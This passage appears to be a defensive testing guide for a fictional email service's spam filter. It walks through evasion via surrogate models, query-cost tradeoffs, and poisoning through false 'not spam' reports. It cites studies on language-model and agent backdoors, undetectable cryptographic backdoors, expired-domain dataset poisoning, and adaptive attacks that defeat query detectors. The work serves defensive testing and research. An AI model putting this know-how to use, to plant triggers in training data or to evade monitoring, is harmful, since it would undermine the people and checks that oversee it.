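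| Data | Best fixed split | AMEBA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 245 | 395 | 61% |
| Measurements of wine | 230 | 241 | 5% |
| RNA sequences | 290 | 411 | 42% |

Even the 5% gain is notable, because a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which fixed split is best. The gain on the spam data fell to 21% with larger changes to the inputs, and was 40% with 2,000 queries and the smaller changes.

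AMEBA often had a lower transfer rate than the best fixed split. On the spam data, between 78% and 84% of its attempts against the random forest succeeded, compared with 89% to 94% for the best split. AMEBA still delivered more messages because it made more attempts, so a tester who compared only transfer rates would have chosen the less dangerous attack.

Much of AMEBA's advantage came from retrying inputs. If it can't alter a message to fool the current surrogate, it puts the message back in the queue to try again after more training. When Calzavara and colleagues removed this feature, AMEBA did worse than the best fixed split against both kinds of tree-based target on the spam data.

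The comparison also favoured AMEBA by giving it more messages to try. The fixed splits took their extra training messages from the 900 messages they were supposed to disguise, so more training left them with fewer to try. AMEBA trained on a separate pool and kept all 900. Some of its gain may come from this advantage rather than from switching between training and attacking, and the experiments don't separate the two.

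*Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Rigaki, 2025) describes MEME, an algorithm that carries out model extraction and evasion together. Rigaki tested it on several malware classifiers and antivirus products and concluded that attackers can produce evasive malware while using queries efficiently.

Fernmail's engineers should therefore test at least one adaptive attack and several fixed splits of the 5,000 messages, for example with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 used for training. They should also let the attacks that use fixed splits retry failed invoices and train on the same pool of messages as the adaptive attack. Otherwise one attack could do better because it had more data, and the engineers could wrongly credit its strategy.

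### Counting the attacker's time

Preparing an invoice on a copy uses no test messages, but it does take computing time. Researchers often compare such attacks at the same number of steps, although some take much longer per step than others. Suya and colleagues compared the success of several attacks that prepare images on surrogates, both by number of steps and by time taken. One attack did slightly worse than another after the same number of steps, but it was nearly twice as fast and did better when both had the same amount of time. The faster attack's success rate was below 20% after the usual number of steps and rose to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough.

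They also found that a tester can stop too early. The attacks fooled all the surrogates almost immediately, while success against the target was still low and continued to rise. If Fernmail's engineers stop rewording an invoice as soon as it passes the copy, they may underestimate what the copy can do. They could save versions of each invoice from different stopping points and measure how often each passes the real filter. More steps didn't always help in the image experiments, so a spammer would have to use some test messages to find the best stopping point.

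Direct attacks can also rank differently when they are compared by running time instead of number of queries. Suya and colleagues compared two attacks that use only the target's decision. One had the higher success rate when queries were scarce, but it needed so much computation to choose each query that the other did much better in the same amount of time. The slower attack would suit a spammer with few test messages and plenty of computing power, while the faster one would suit someone who runs the target model on their own hardware, where queries may be unlimited.

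### When some queries cost more than others

Some test messages are also riskier for the spammer than others. If Fernmail blocks a message, it may suspend the account that sent it, whereas a harmless message that Fernmail delivers attracts no attention. For this reason, *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) counts only the queries that would get an attacker noticed.

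This could favour the copy. A direct search starts from an invoice that the filter blocks, so most of its early attempts are likely to be blocked too. Someone training a copy has more freedom and can use plenty of ordinary mail. Suppose that each route delivers 50 fake invoices at the following cost:

| Route | Delivered test messages | Blocked test messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
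| Copy, then evade | 3,600 | 900 | 4,500 |

Direct search takes fewer messages in total than attacking through a copied model, but more of its messages are blocked. If Fernmail closes an account after ten blocked messages, direct search uses up 240 accounts, compared with 90 for the copied-model route.

If a delivered message costs the spammer p and a blocked one costs b, the two routes cost the same when

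600p + 2,400b = 3,600p + 900b

which gives b = 2p. The copy is the cheaper route whenever a blocked message costs more than twice as much as a delivered one. That seems likely if a delivered message costs almost nothing and a blocked one may cost an account.

The result depends on how the spammer trains the copy. Training it only on ordinary mail would result in few blocked messages, but the copy might learn little about what the filter blocks. If the spammer needed 2,700 blocked messages and 1,800 delivered ones to train a useful copy and send the invoices, this route would require more of both than the attack without a copy. Fernmail's engineers should record delivered and blocked messages separately for every route, including those used for training. They can then compare the routes at several values of b/p, since they are unlikely to know exactly how much a blocked message costs a spammer.

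## Testing whether planted training data makes evasion possible

Planted reports change the filter itself, so Fernmail's engineers need to compare a poisoned filter with a clean one. What they should look for depends on the kind of damage the reports do.

### What planted data can do

The best-known effect is a backdoor, which lets the spammer disguise any number of messages as long as each one contains the trigger phrase.

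Planted data can also make a model misclassify one chosen input that the attacker never alters. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes these attacks for cases where the attacker can't change the input, such as emails that somebody else writes. An expert would consider the planted examples correctly labeled, so an attacker can put them online and wait for a company to collect them. A spammer could use this approach to get one particular fake invoice delivered to thousands of customers. Each time the engineers retrain the filter, they learn only whether the attack worked for one invoice, so to estimate a success rate they might have to choose 30 invoices and retrain separately for each.

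Some poisoning leaves a model accurate on ordinary inputs but makes it generally easier to fool with small changes. *Deferred Poisoning* (2024) describes a way to do this by increasing the curvature of the loss around each input. If the loss has zero slope at an input, a change of length e raises it by about ½ × c × e², where c is the curvature in that direction. With e = 0.5, the loss rises by 0.25 if c is 2 and by 5 if c is 40. A tester who used only unaltered inputs would see no difference between these two models.

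Adversarial training may not prevent planted data from making evasion possible. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021), a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on poisoned CIFAR10 photographs correctly classified only 0.57% of altered test images, compared with 51.71% after the same training on clean photographs. The developer might not have noticed, because the poisoned model's accuracy on altered *training* images was over 95%, compared with about 70% for the clean model.

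Fernmail's engineers should test for a loss of robustness by running the same evasion search against a clean filter and a poisoned one. Reusing messages that fooled the clean filter isn't enough, because the poisoned filter may have different weaknesses.

### Running the test safely

The engineers need an isolated copy of the training pipeline that can't deliver mail or send a new filter to the live service. They load it with a fixed set of past reports so every filter in the experiment learns from the same starting data.

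For the trigger, they choose a harmless marker, such as the made-up phrase "Quillstone dispatch 4471", and confirm that it appears nowhere in the existing mail. The payment links in the test invoices should lead to a page that Fernmail controls.

The planted data should enter only through channels open to an outsider. The engineers can create simulated customer accounts in the isolated copy, send them messages containing the marker, and report those messages as "not spam". Writing the reports straight into the database would bypass any limits on new accounts and any checks on what users submit. If the accounts file 600 reports and 400 reach the training set, the engineers should record both numbers, because the spammer would have to file all 600 for the filter to learn from 400.

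Next they train several pairs of filters, say five. Within each pair, the past reports and the random seed are the same, and only the planted reports differ. Each pair uses a different seed and, if possible, reports from different weeks.

After the experiment, the engineers delete the poisoned filters, the planted reports and any backups. They also run messages with and without the marker through the live filter to check that nothing from the test has leaked into it.

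For each pair of filters, they should measure:

- *The poison count and share.* If 400 planted reports reach a training set of 200,000, the share is 0.2%.
- *Accuracy on clean mail*, including how much legitimate mail the filter blocks. Fernmail would probably notice a poisoned filter that blocked many more customer messages than usual.
- *Triggered success*, which is the share of fake invoices containing the marker that get through.
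- *Survival.* The engineers apply Fernmail's usual data checks and retrain, then continue the weekly retraining with clean reports and measure triggered success after each round.

How long the backdoor survives depends partly on how long old reports stay in the training set. If Fernmail trains on the last eight weeks of reports, the planted ones drop out in the ninth week. If each new filter starts from the previous one, the backdoor might last longer than the reports that created it.

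### The two-by-two comparison

Triggered success alone can overstate what the planted reports did. The marker might help spam through a clean filter, perhaps because it looks like a delivery reference. The planted reports might also weaken the filter against all spam. The engineers can separate these effects by sending every fake invoice, with and without the marker, to both filters in each pair. Suppose these are the average shares that get through:

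| | With the marker | Without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned filters | 62% | 3% |
| Clean filters | 10% | 2% |

On the poisoned filters, the marker raises the success rate by 59 percentage points. On the clean filters, it raises it by 8, which the spammer could have achieved without poisoning anything. The effect of the backdoor is the difference:

(62 − 3) − (10 − 2) = 51 percentage points

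If the poisoned filters had let through 58% of the invoices without the marker, the calculation would be (62 − 58) − (10 − 2) = −4. The planted reports would then have weakened the filter against fake invoices in general rather than created a backdoor. The spammer would still get 62% of marked invoices through, but other people sending similar spam would get nearly as many through without the marker, and customers would soon complain to Fernmail.

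The effect can also vary between pairs of filters, which the average alone doesn't show. Suppose five pairs give effects of 58, 55, 51, 49 and 42 points. The average is 51, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43 to 59. Testing more invoices on a single pair wouldn't reveal this variation, because it would only measure that one poisoned filter more precisely.

Another useful test is to change the marker slightly, for example to "Quillstone dispatch 4472". If invoices with the changed marker also pass, the filter has learned a broader rule than the spammer intended. Fernmail might then find the backdoor more easily, but other phrases would also trigger it.

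### Malware detectors that learn from public submissions

Companies that make malware detectors often train them on files that the public submits to shared platforms. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied how an attacker could exploit this in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. Antivirus engines label the submitted files, so the attacker can't choose the labels. Instead, the attacker adds a pattern to harmless files, which the engines correctly label as harmless, and later adds the same pattern to malware. Fernmail is more exposed in this respect because its users choose the labels.

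The main experiments used a training set of 600,000 Windows files, half of them malicious, with 2,351 features per file. In the worst case tested, the attacker could change any feature. With 6,000 planted files (1% of the training set) and a pattern of eight features, a detector based on decision trees detected fewer than 3% of the malicious files marked with the pattern. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. With 1,500 planted files, the best attack still reduced detection of marked malware to below 50%.

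Real programs restrict the attacker much more, because changing some features would break the file or alter other features. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could reliably edit 17 features and repeated the attack using only those. They also tried filtering the training data with an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual examples. The table gives results for the tree-based detector with 6,000 planted files.

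| How the attacker chose the pattern | Marked malware missed | Missed after filtering | Planted files removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values of important features | 40.7% | 0.8% | 6,000 |
| Common values that favour neither class | 44.2% | 0.8% | 6,000 |
| A combination already found in harmless files | 16.8% | 16.3% | 204 |

The pattern that looked least dangerous before filtering was the most dangerous afterwards, because it resembled ordinary harmless software. Fernmail should therefore test each kind of trigger with its data checks switched on, not just the one that works best without them.

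The successful filtering also depended on Severi and colleagues' assumption that the defender knew the attacker would target important features. They applied the isolation forest to the 32 most important ones. When they applied it to all the features, it found only about 1% of the planted files.

They then ran marked files in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing software. Harmless files always stayed harmless, but only 61% to 66% of the successfully marked malware still behaved maliciously. If evasion and malicious behaviour were unrelated, an attack that hid 44.2% of marked malware from the detector would leave only about 27% to 29% both hidden and working.

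An attacker can also design the pattern on a surrogate, as in the last path in Fernmail's table, which combines copying with planted reports. Severi and colleagues used a neural network to choose a pattern, then planted it in the training data of the tree-based detector. When the attacker could choose features freely, 1% poisoning lowered the detector's accuracy on marked malware by about 82 percentage points. In a much harder setting, the attacker could edit only 17 features and had a fifth of the training data to build the surrogate. Accuracy then fell by about 11 points with 1% poisoning and 40 points with 4%. These surrogates used the target's features, which a spammer might not know.

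The study also shows why the trigger needs to be tested on clean filters. Severi and colleagues measured evasion only on malware that the clean detector had recognised, but they also ran harmless files containing the trigger through clean detectors. With some trigger patterns, the clean neural network classified nearly all of these files as malware. A trigger can therefore make an input look more suspicious to a model that has not been poisoned. In Fernmail's test, messages with such a phrase would get past the clean filters less often than messages without it, and the planted reports' measured effect in the two-by-two comparison would include overcoming that disadvantage.

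### Whether the number or the share of planted examples matters

Severi and colleagues added planted files to a training set of fixed size, so the number of planted files and their share of the set rose together. The difference matters to a growing company like Fernmail. If success depends on the share, a spammer has to file ten times as many reports when Fernmail's training set becomes ten times as large. If it depends on the number, the spammer needs no more reports than before, so growth doesn't protect Fernmail.

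For language models, the evidence so far suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish, and trained every configuration with three random seeds, 72 models in total.

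The researchers compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, using perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 planted documents, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

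Fernmail can separate the two explanations with three experiments:

| Planted reports | Training set | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200,000 | 0.2% |
| 400 | 2,000,000 | 0.02% |
| 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.2% |

If 400 planted reports work equally well in both training sets, their number matters more than their share of the training data. If 400 fail in the larger set but 4,000 succeed, their share matters more.

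The engineers can't assume that 250 planted reports would be enough, or that 100 would be harmless, because Souly and colleagues tested narrow behaviours, mainly producing gibberish and switching from English to German. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models to drop a safeguard in response to a trigger, but left open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. A spam filter is also a different kind of model from the ones they tested, and spam with a planted phrase still contains plenty of other evidence that it is spam.

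How the planted examples were spread through training also made some difference. In the German experiments, when each batch of training data contained more poisoned examples, more of them were needed in total for the attack to work. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to be trained on poisoned data in a certain number of separate updates. For Fernmail, this is a reason to compare 400 reports filed in one week with 50 a week for eight weeks.

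They also continued training the German-switching models on clean text. The backdoors gradually weakened at different speeds. One became weaker than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 further steps. A single measurement after retraining could therefore give the wrong ranking, so Fernmail should track how well backdoors survive over several weeks.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) provides some evidence that backdoors can survive the later training that turns a language model into a usable assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. It covers models trained to carry out tasks on a computer, with poisoned examples making up 0.1% of their initial training data. In models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, one of two ways of writing the poisoned examples created backdoors that survived all of the later training on clean data. The other way produced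 a much weaker backdoor.

Clean models in this study never produced the attacker's output, with or without the trigger, and poisoned models produced it at most 0.06% of the time without the trigger. The attack's success when the trigger was present was therefore almost entirely due to the poisoning. After their initial training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for clean ones, so ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the poisoning. But the study poisoned 0.1% of the training data, a much larger share than Souly and colleagues needed, and the results don't show whether the effect of 250 poisoned documents would survive the same later training.

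### Whether outsiders can reach the training data

Many poisoning experiments assume that the attacker can alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested this assumption for large public datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a web domain's registration expires, anyone can buy the domain and replace the images there. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

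To learn whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought some expired domains and logged the requests. They answered each request for an image with a "not found" error, so they didn't poison anyone's data. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

In a separate test on a local copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) made the trained model misclassify one chosen image in 60% of attempts. The attacker could choose which captioned images to replace but could not change the captions.

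An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Many training datasets use periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but if an attacker edited an article just before its turn, the snapshot would keep the edit even after editors reversed it. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from past edit records that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They acknowledged that bans and limits on editing would probably reduce this figure.

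The researchers searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none. Their results are evidence that the attack is possible, but they don't measure how often attackers use it. Fernmail's retraining schedule is its equivalent of the Wikipedia problem. If retraining always starts at midnight on Sunday, the engineers should try filing the planted reports both earlier in the week and at 11 p.m., when staff would have only an hour to find them.

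### Designing the input and the poisoning together

An attacker who plants a few reports and also changes a few words could do much better than one who uses only one of these methods. Fernmail might conclude that neither method is a serious risk if it tests them separately and finds that each has little effect.

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied image classifiers for which the attacker designs the altered input and the poisoned model together. The attacker looks for an input x and model parameters θ that minimise

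ℓ(x; θ) + λ ℓ_f(x) + ν ℓ_s(θ)

Here ℓ measures how far the model is from giving the answer the attacker wants, ℓ_f measures how much the input has changed, and ℓ_s measures how much the poisoning disturbs the model's answers to other inputs. The weights λ and ν set how much the attacker cares about keeping each kind of change small. The method alternates between improving the input with the model fixed and improving the model with the input fixed. It typically settled within 20 rounds.

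In an experiment on skin-cancer screening, Pang and colleagues limited both the change to the input and the disturbance to the model's other answers to 0.2, on scales from 0 to 1. The model's confidence in the attacker's chosen answer was about 0.25 when they altered only the input, about 0.4 when they poisoned only the model, and more than 0.8 when they did both, which is higher than the sum of the separate results.

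Combining poisoning with a changed input can also make the attack harder to notice. For traffic signs, increasing the input change from 0 to 0.05 reduced the poisoning's effect on other inputs by about half, so an attacker can hide the poisoning much better by changing the input slightly. After adversarial retraining of the poisoned skin-cancer models, ordinary evasion succeeded less than 40% of the time, while the joint attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time, even though its changes were limited to a thirtieth of the size.

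These attackers had more power than Fernmail's spammer, who can only file reports. They supplied the whole trained model, as someone might by publishing one for others to reuse. The exact gains may not apply to email, but the engineers can check for the same kind of interaction by testing planted reports and rewording together. They could try 0, 50, 200 and 400 planted reports with 0, 3 and 6 reworded words, for a total of 12 combinations. For each combination, they should search for the wording that best evades that particular filter.

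A random marker phrase is a good way to confirm that the pipeline can learn a backdoor, but a spammer would look for a phrase that the filter already slightly trusts, which might need fewer planted reports. The engineers should therefore try other phrases in a second round, and they can use a copied filter to choose them. These phrases will probably do better on clean filters too, so the engineers must repeat all four measurements for each one.

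### Backdoors that efficient tests can't find

Fernmail knows the trigger for a backdoor it planted itself, so it can measure that backdoor. Finding an unknown backdoor is much harder, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method exists in some cases.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount.

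One construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The company can add this kind of backdoor to any classifier. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help them make new ones.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the model's parameters and training data. It applies to certain simple types of model that use random numbers in training. The company uses the correct data and training procedure but secretly chooses the random numbers to create the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing this model from an honestly trained one would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

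So a white-box search can't certify a filter from an untrusted supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a model could be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one even though every input has a small change that fools it. Fernmail could still check every rewording on a short list, but the trigger might not be on it.

The constructions require control of the training itself, which a spammer pressing "not spam" doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, judging by existing defences, backdoors planted through data alone would probably be detectable.

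*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026 preprint) proves a related limit on attacks in which the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers affects only the labels of the planted data. Such an attack can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, because if a model can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

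Suppose the poisoned model misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and reacts wrongly to a share ε₀ of other inputs. The defender's version of the rule is then wrong on at most

ε₁ × Pr[triggered] + ε₀ × Pr[not triggered]

of all inputs. In Fernmail's worked example, ε₁ is 38%, because 62% of marked invoices passed, and ε₀ is 3%. If half the invoices contain the marker, the reconstructed rule would be wrong on up to 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.5, or about 20% of them.

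In practice, the examples are hard to get, because Fernmail would need to know that some delivered spam contained a trigger before it could use that spam to work out the rule. Kaneko's result covers reconstructing the rule but not noticing that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work. Severi and colleagues' attack appears to fall outside this result, since it plants the pattern in harmless files and uses it in malware.

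Fernmail can use the pipeline test to estimate how easily an outsider could plant a backdoor, but not to establish that the current filter has none. If the pipeline starts from a supplier's pretrained model that already contains a hidden backdoor, both the clean and the poisoned filters may inherit it, and the two-by-two comparison won't reveal it. Weekly retraining may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training.

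## Repeating the tests with defences in place

So far, Fernmail's engineers have mostly attacked the filter on its own. A working mail service also has other defences, such as limits on test messages and checks on users' reports. Each defence blocks only some attack paths, and a few can make another path easier. The engineers therefore need to repeat every test with the defences switched on.

### Which defence acts at which stage

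OWASP lists three defences that hinder an attacker's search for an input that fools the model: limiting the number of queries, detecting suspicious series of queries, and hiding the model's confidence scores. It drops all three from its recommendations against transfer attacks, because the attacker searches on a surrogate that the target's owner can't monitor or slow down. It also drops them for evasion after poisoning, because an attacker such as a spammer who has planted a trigger already knows what to put in the message and doesn't need to search.

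These defences can still make it harder to build the surrogate. A spammer who wants to copy Fernmail's filter has to send thousands of test messages, all subject to Fernmail's limits and detectors. For this reason, OWASP adds protection against copying to its list for transfer attacks. That protection doesn't help if the spammer trains a surrogate on public mail. OWASP also points out that another company's closed model can serve as a surrogate if its limits and detection are weaker, so a spammer might practise on the filter of one of Fernmail's rivals.

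For Fernmail, the defences line up with the stages like this:

| Defence | Searching on the live filter | Building a copy | Searching on a surrogate | Planting reports | Sending the finished invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on test messages | Slows it | Slows it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Detector for similar messages | May catch it | Little effect | No effect | No effect | May catch mass mailings |
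| Detector for copying | Little effect | May catch it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Hidden scores | Slows it | May make the copy less useful | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Checks on reports | No effect | No effect | No effect | May remove them | No effect |
| Training on reworded spam | Makes it harder | May make it easier | No effect | May help the spammer | Blocks more invoices |
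| Comparison with a distorted message | Makes it harder | Little effect | No effect | No effect | May catch it |

None of the defences affects the search on a surrogate, so Fernmail can only make the surrogate harder to build, or block the invoices that the search produces.

The comparison in the last row works on a single message, regardless of how the spammer prepared it. The system classifies each input twice, once as received and once after small random changes, and OWASP treats a large difference between the results as a sign of evasion. Fernmail could delete a few random words from each message. If an invoice passes only because it contains "Quillstone dispatch 4471", losing one of those words might get it blocked. But legitimate messages that score close to the threshold would also change category. OWASP also warns that more robust triggers need stronger and more varied distortion.

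A limit on test messages slows an attack down. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query per minute. If Fernmail allows each account 100 test messages a day, a spammer with one account needs 40 days to send the 4,000 messages needed to copy the filter, and Fernmail will have retrained the filter five times by then. With 40 accounts, the spammer needs one day. OWASP therefore suggests an overall limit as well as one for each user.

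### Detecting attackers from their queries

Fernmail would probably need separate detectors for copying and direct search, because the two involve different patterns of messages. A spammer building a copy of the filter sends varied messages to learn how it treats each kind, while a spammer searching directly sends many slight variations of one invoice.

*PRADA* (2018), by Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, describes a detector for model extraction. For each new query from a user, the detector measures the distance to the closest earlier query that received the same answer. An ordinary user's distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many extraction methods create artificial inputs at set distances from earlier ones, which distorts the curve. Once the detector has more than 100 distances for a user, it raises an alarm if they fit a bell curve too poorly.

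On a classifier of handwritten digits, the detector caught three extraction methods after 120, 130 and 5,560 queries, with no false alarms. On traffic signs, a threshold that produced no false alarms missed one of four methods. A stricter threshold caught all four but raised many false alarms on series of photographs of the same sign, like those a car takes as it approaches.

The alarm may also come too late to prevent evasion. Two of the methods sent 430 real traffic-sign images before the detector caught them. In a separate experiment, Juuti and colleagues built copies from only 215 real images and the target's decisions. Images prepared on these copies fooled the target 91% of the time, although the changes were large, up to 64 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Making the target give one particular wrong answer was much harder. It worked 17% of the time with 430 images and 85% after about 110,000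 queries, so early detection would have stopped most of those attacks. Fernmail should test copies built from only as many messages as a spammer could send before the alarm.

Juuti and colleagues also estimated that, to avoid detection, an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked would need to make at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one. A spammer limited to 5,000 messages would then have between about 450 and 1,250 left for training the copy.

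The detector caught most attacks soon after they switched from real images to artificial ones, but some attackers never switch. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) notes that detectors of this kind don't catch every attack. The extraction method in its experiments sends only existing pictures, so such a detector might have less to find. A spammer could likewise build a copy of a spam filter using only real emails.

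Detectors for direct search look for nearly identical inputs. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that an earlier detector, which reset each time it caught a query, found only a small proportion of an attack's queries. Blacklight reduces every query to a set of short codes and rejects any query whose codes overlap too much with those of an earlier one. It compares queries from all users, so opening more accounts doesn't help the attacker. Researchers have proposed similar defences against copying, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

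*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested Blacklight and three other detectors against six direct attacks, each in its standard form and in a form that adapted to the detector. The table gives the highest success rate of any attack and the average number of queries used by the best adaptive attack.

| Detector and task | Standard attacks | Adaptive attacks | Queries |
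|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, small photographs | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight, faces | 0% | 100% | 7,719 |
| Malware detector's defence | 91% | 100% | 615 |

Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries would cost an attacker only $1 to $18 at the prices of online services. Blacklight's designers had calculated that the fastest attack would take about three years, but their estimate covered only an attacker who adapts by waiting for the detector to clear its records each day. Fernmail's engineers should treat a result of 0% as provisional until someone who understands the detector has tried to defeat it.

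Harmless inputs can also resemble one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which a similarity detector may flag as an attack. Fernmail would have this problem with newsletters and monthly bills, which often differ only in a name and an amount.

### Hiding the scores

If Fernmail finds that its filter writes scores in the headers of delivered mail, removing the scores seems an obvious improvement. Whether a test shows the benefit depends on what the engineers measure.

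Juuti and colleagues trained some copies on the target's scores for every category and others on its decisions alone. Using scores raised agreement with the target by at most three percentage points but had a much larger effect on evasion, so a tester who measured only agreement would have concluded that hiding the scores achieved almost nothing. With 50 queried images per category, inputs prepared on a copy of the digit classifier fooled the original 65% of the time when the copy had learned from scores, and 48% when it had learned from decisions. For traffic signs, the inputs made the target give a particular wrong answer 35% of the time with scores and 25% without.

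OWASP warns that an attacker can still estimate hidden scores by sending similar inputs and seeing when the decision changes. It recommends testing how much protection hiding the scores gives rather than assuming that it works.

### Checking the training data

Checks on where data came from can prevent some kinds of poisoning. OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends storing a hash for each entry in a dataset. A hash is a short code calculated from the entry's contents, so if someone replaces an image at a web address, the new image's code won't match the stored one. It also recommends that suppliers sign their models cryptographically and that companies keep training data in separate areas that few people can access.

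These measures would help Fernmail if someone broke into its database or tampered with mail from an outside supplier. They would do little to stop customers from filing false reports with the "not spam" button, because a matching hash proves only that a report hasn't changed since the customer filed it.

Fernmail could limit the influence of each customer account's reports. Suppose a spammer files 600 reports in one week from 60 new accounts, and Fernmail counts only three reports a week from any new account. Then only 180 reports reach the training set. A spammer with 200 new accounts could still get all 600 through, so this test, like the query budget, should allow for multiple accounts.

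Fernmail could also filter out reports that look unusual. How well this works depends heavily on the trigger, as it did in Severi and colleagues' malware experiment.

Data checks can make the spam filter less accurate even when nobody is attacking. If they discard 2% of 200,000 honest reports, the filter has 4,000 fewer examples to learn from, and those may be the unusual ones that would help it most. The engineers should train one filter on clean reports with the data checks and another without them, then compare how much ordinary mail each misclassifies.

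### When one defence weakens another

Adversarial training can make evasion much harder, as Djilani and colleagues found with photographs. Fernmail could do this by training its filter on reworded spam, correctly labelled as spam. But this may also make the filter easier to copy.

Khaled and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without altered images and then extracted copies of each. The attacker saw the target's scores for every category and queried it with pictures unrelated to its task. For a classifier of house numbers, the copies agreed with the target as follows:

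| Queries | Standard target | Eight adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.50% | 59.73% to 65.83% |
| 25,000 | 72.01% | 72.62% to 78.74% |
| 50,000 | 84.84% | 84.62% to 87.37% |

The difference was largest when queries were scarce, as they would be under a limit on test messages. By 50,000 queries it had mostly disappeared, and one adversarially trained target was slightly harder to copy than the standard one. The lowest figures for 15,000 and 25,000 queries may be wrong, because the paper gives identical results for two different targets at each of those query counts. Khaled and colleagues found a similar pattern on two other image datasets, but they used only one extraction method, and the effect may differ for a target that returns only decisions.

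They also found that copies of adversarially trained models were themselves harder to fool. They didn't use the copies to attack the originals, so their results don't show whether adversarial training makes it easier or harder to extract a model and then evade it. Several transfer studies suggest that a robust copy may be a better surrogate for a robust target, but the target is also harder to fool by any method.

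Fernmail can settle this for its own filter by counting delivered invoices. Suppose training on reworded spam raises a copy's agreement with the filter on blocked mail from 80% to 86%, while the invoices delivered with the copy's help fall from 51 to 22. The training is then worthwhile against this path, because the spammer delivers fewer than half as many invoices even with a better copy.

Training on reworded spam might still help a spammer who plants reports. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) reported that making image classifiers more robust to altered inputs also made them more vulnerable to backdoors. The engineers can check for this by adding reworded spam to the training data of both the clean and poisoned filters and repeating the comparison. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan's survey of unintended interactions between defences and risks would give them other combinations to check.

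### Following the attack to its final goal

A defence can appear to work because the tester stops too early. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found this problem in tests of defences against copying language models. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they report that every earlier study they know of measured the copy's performance immediately after copying. A serious competitor would probably keep training the copy.

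Antidistillation sampling alters a model's answers so that a copy trained on them performs worse. Researchers applied it at three strengths to a small model trained to solve maths problems, which lowered that model's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. They then trained an even smaller model on the first model's answers.

Immediately after copying, copies trained on altered answers did worse than one trained on unaltered answers, so the defence seemed to work. The researchers then trained the copies further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The copies made under the two weaker settings almost caught up with the one trained on unaltered answers. They also did better than a model that had the same further training but no copied answers, so the attacker still benefited from copying. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, but it also ruined the original model's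 answers.

The experiment used small models and maths problems, and measured ability rather than evasion. Javaheri and colleagues argue that real attackers would probably also continue training larger models, but they didn't test the defence at that scale.

Other recent results on altered outputs are mixed. *JudgeStealer* (2026) concludes that altering outputs had little effect on attempts to copy language models that grade answers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports that its own defence still harmed copies when the attacker used a paraphrasing model to rewrite the answers before training on them. It also notes that most studies assume the attacker does not try this.

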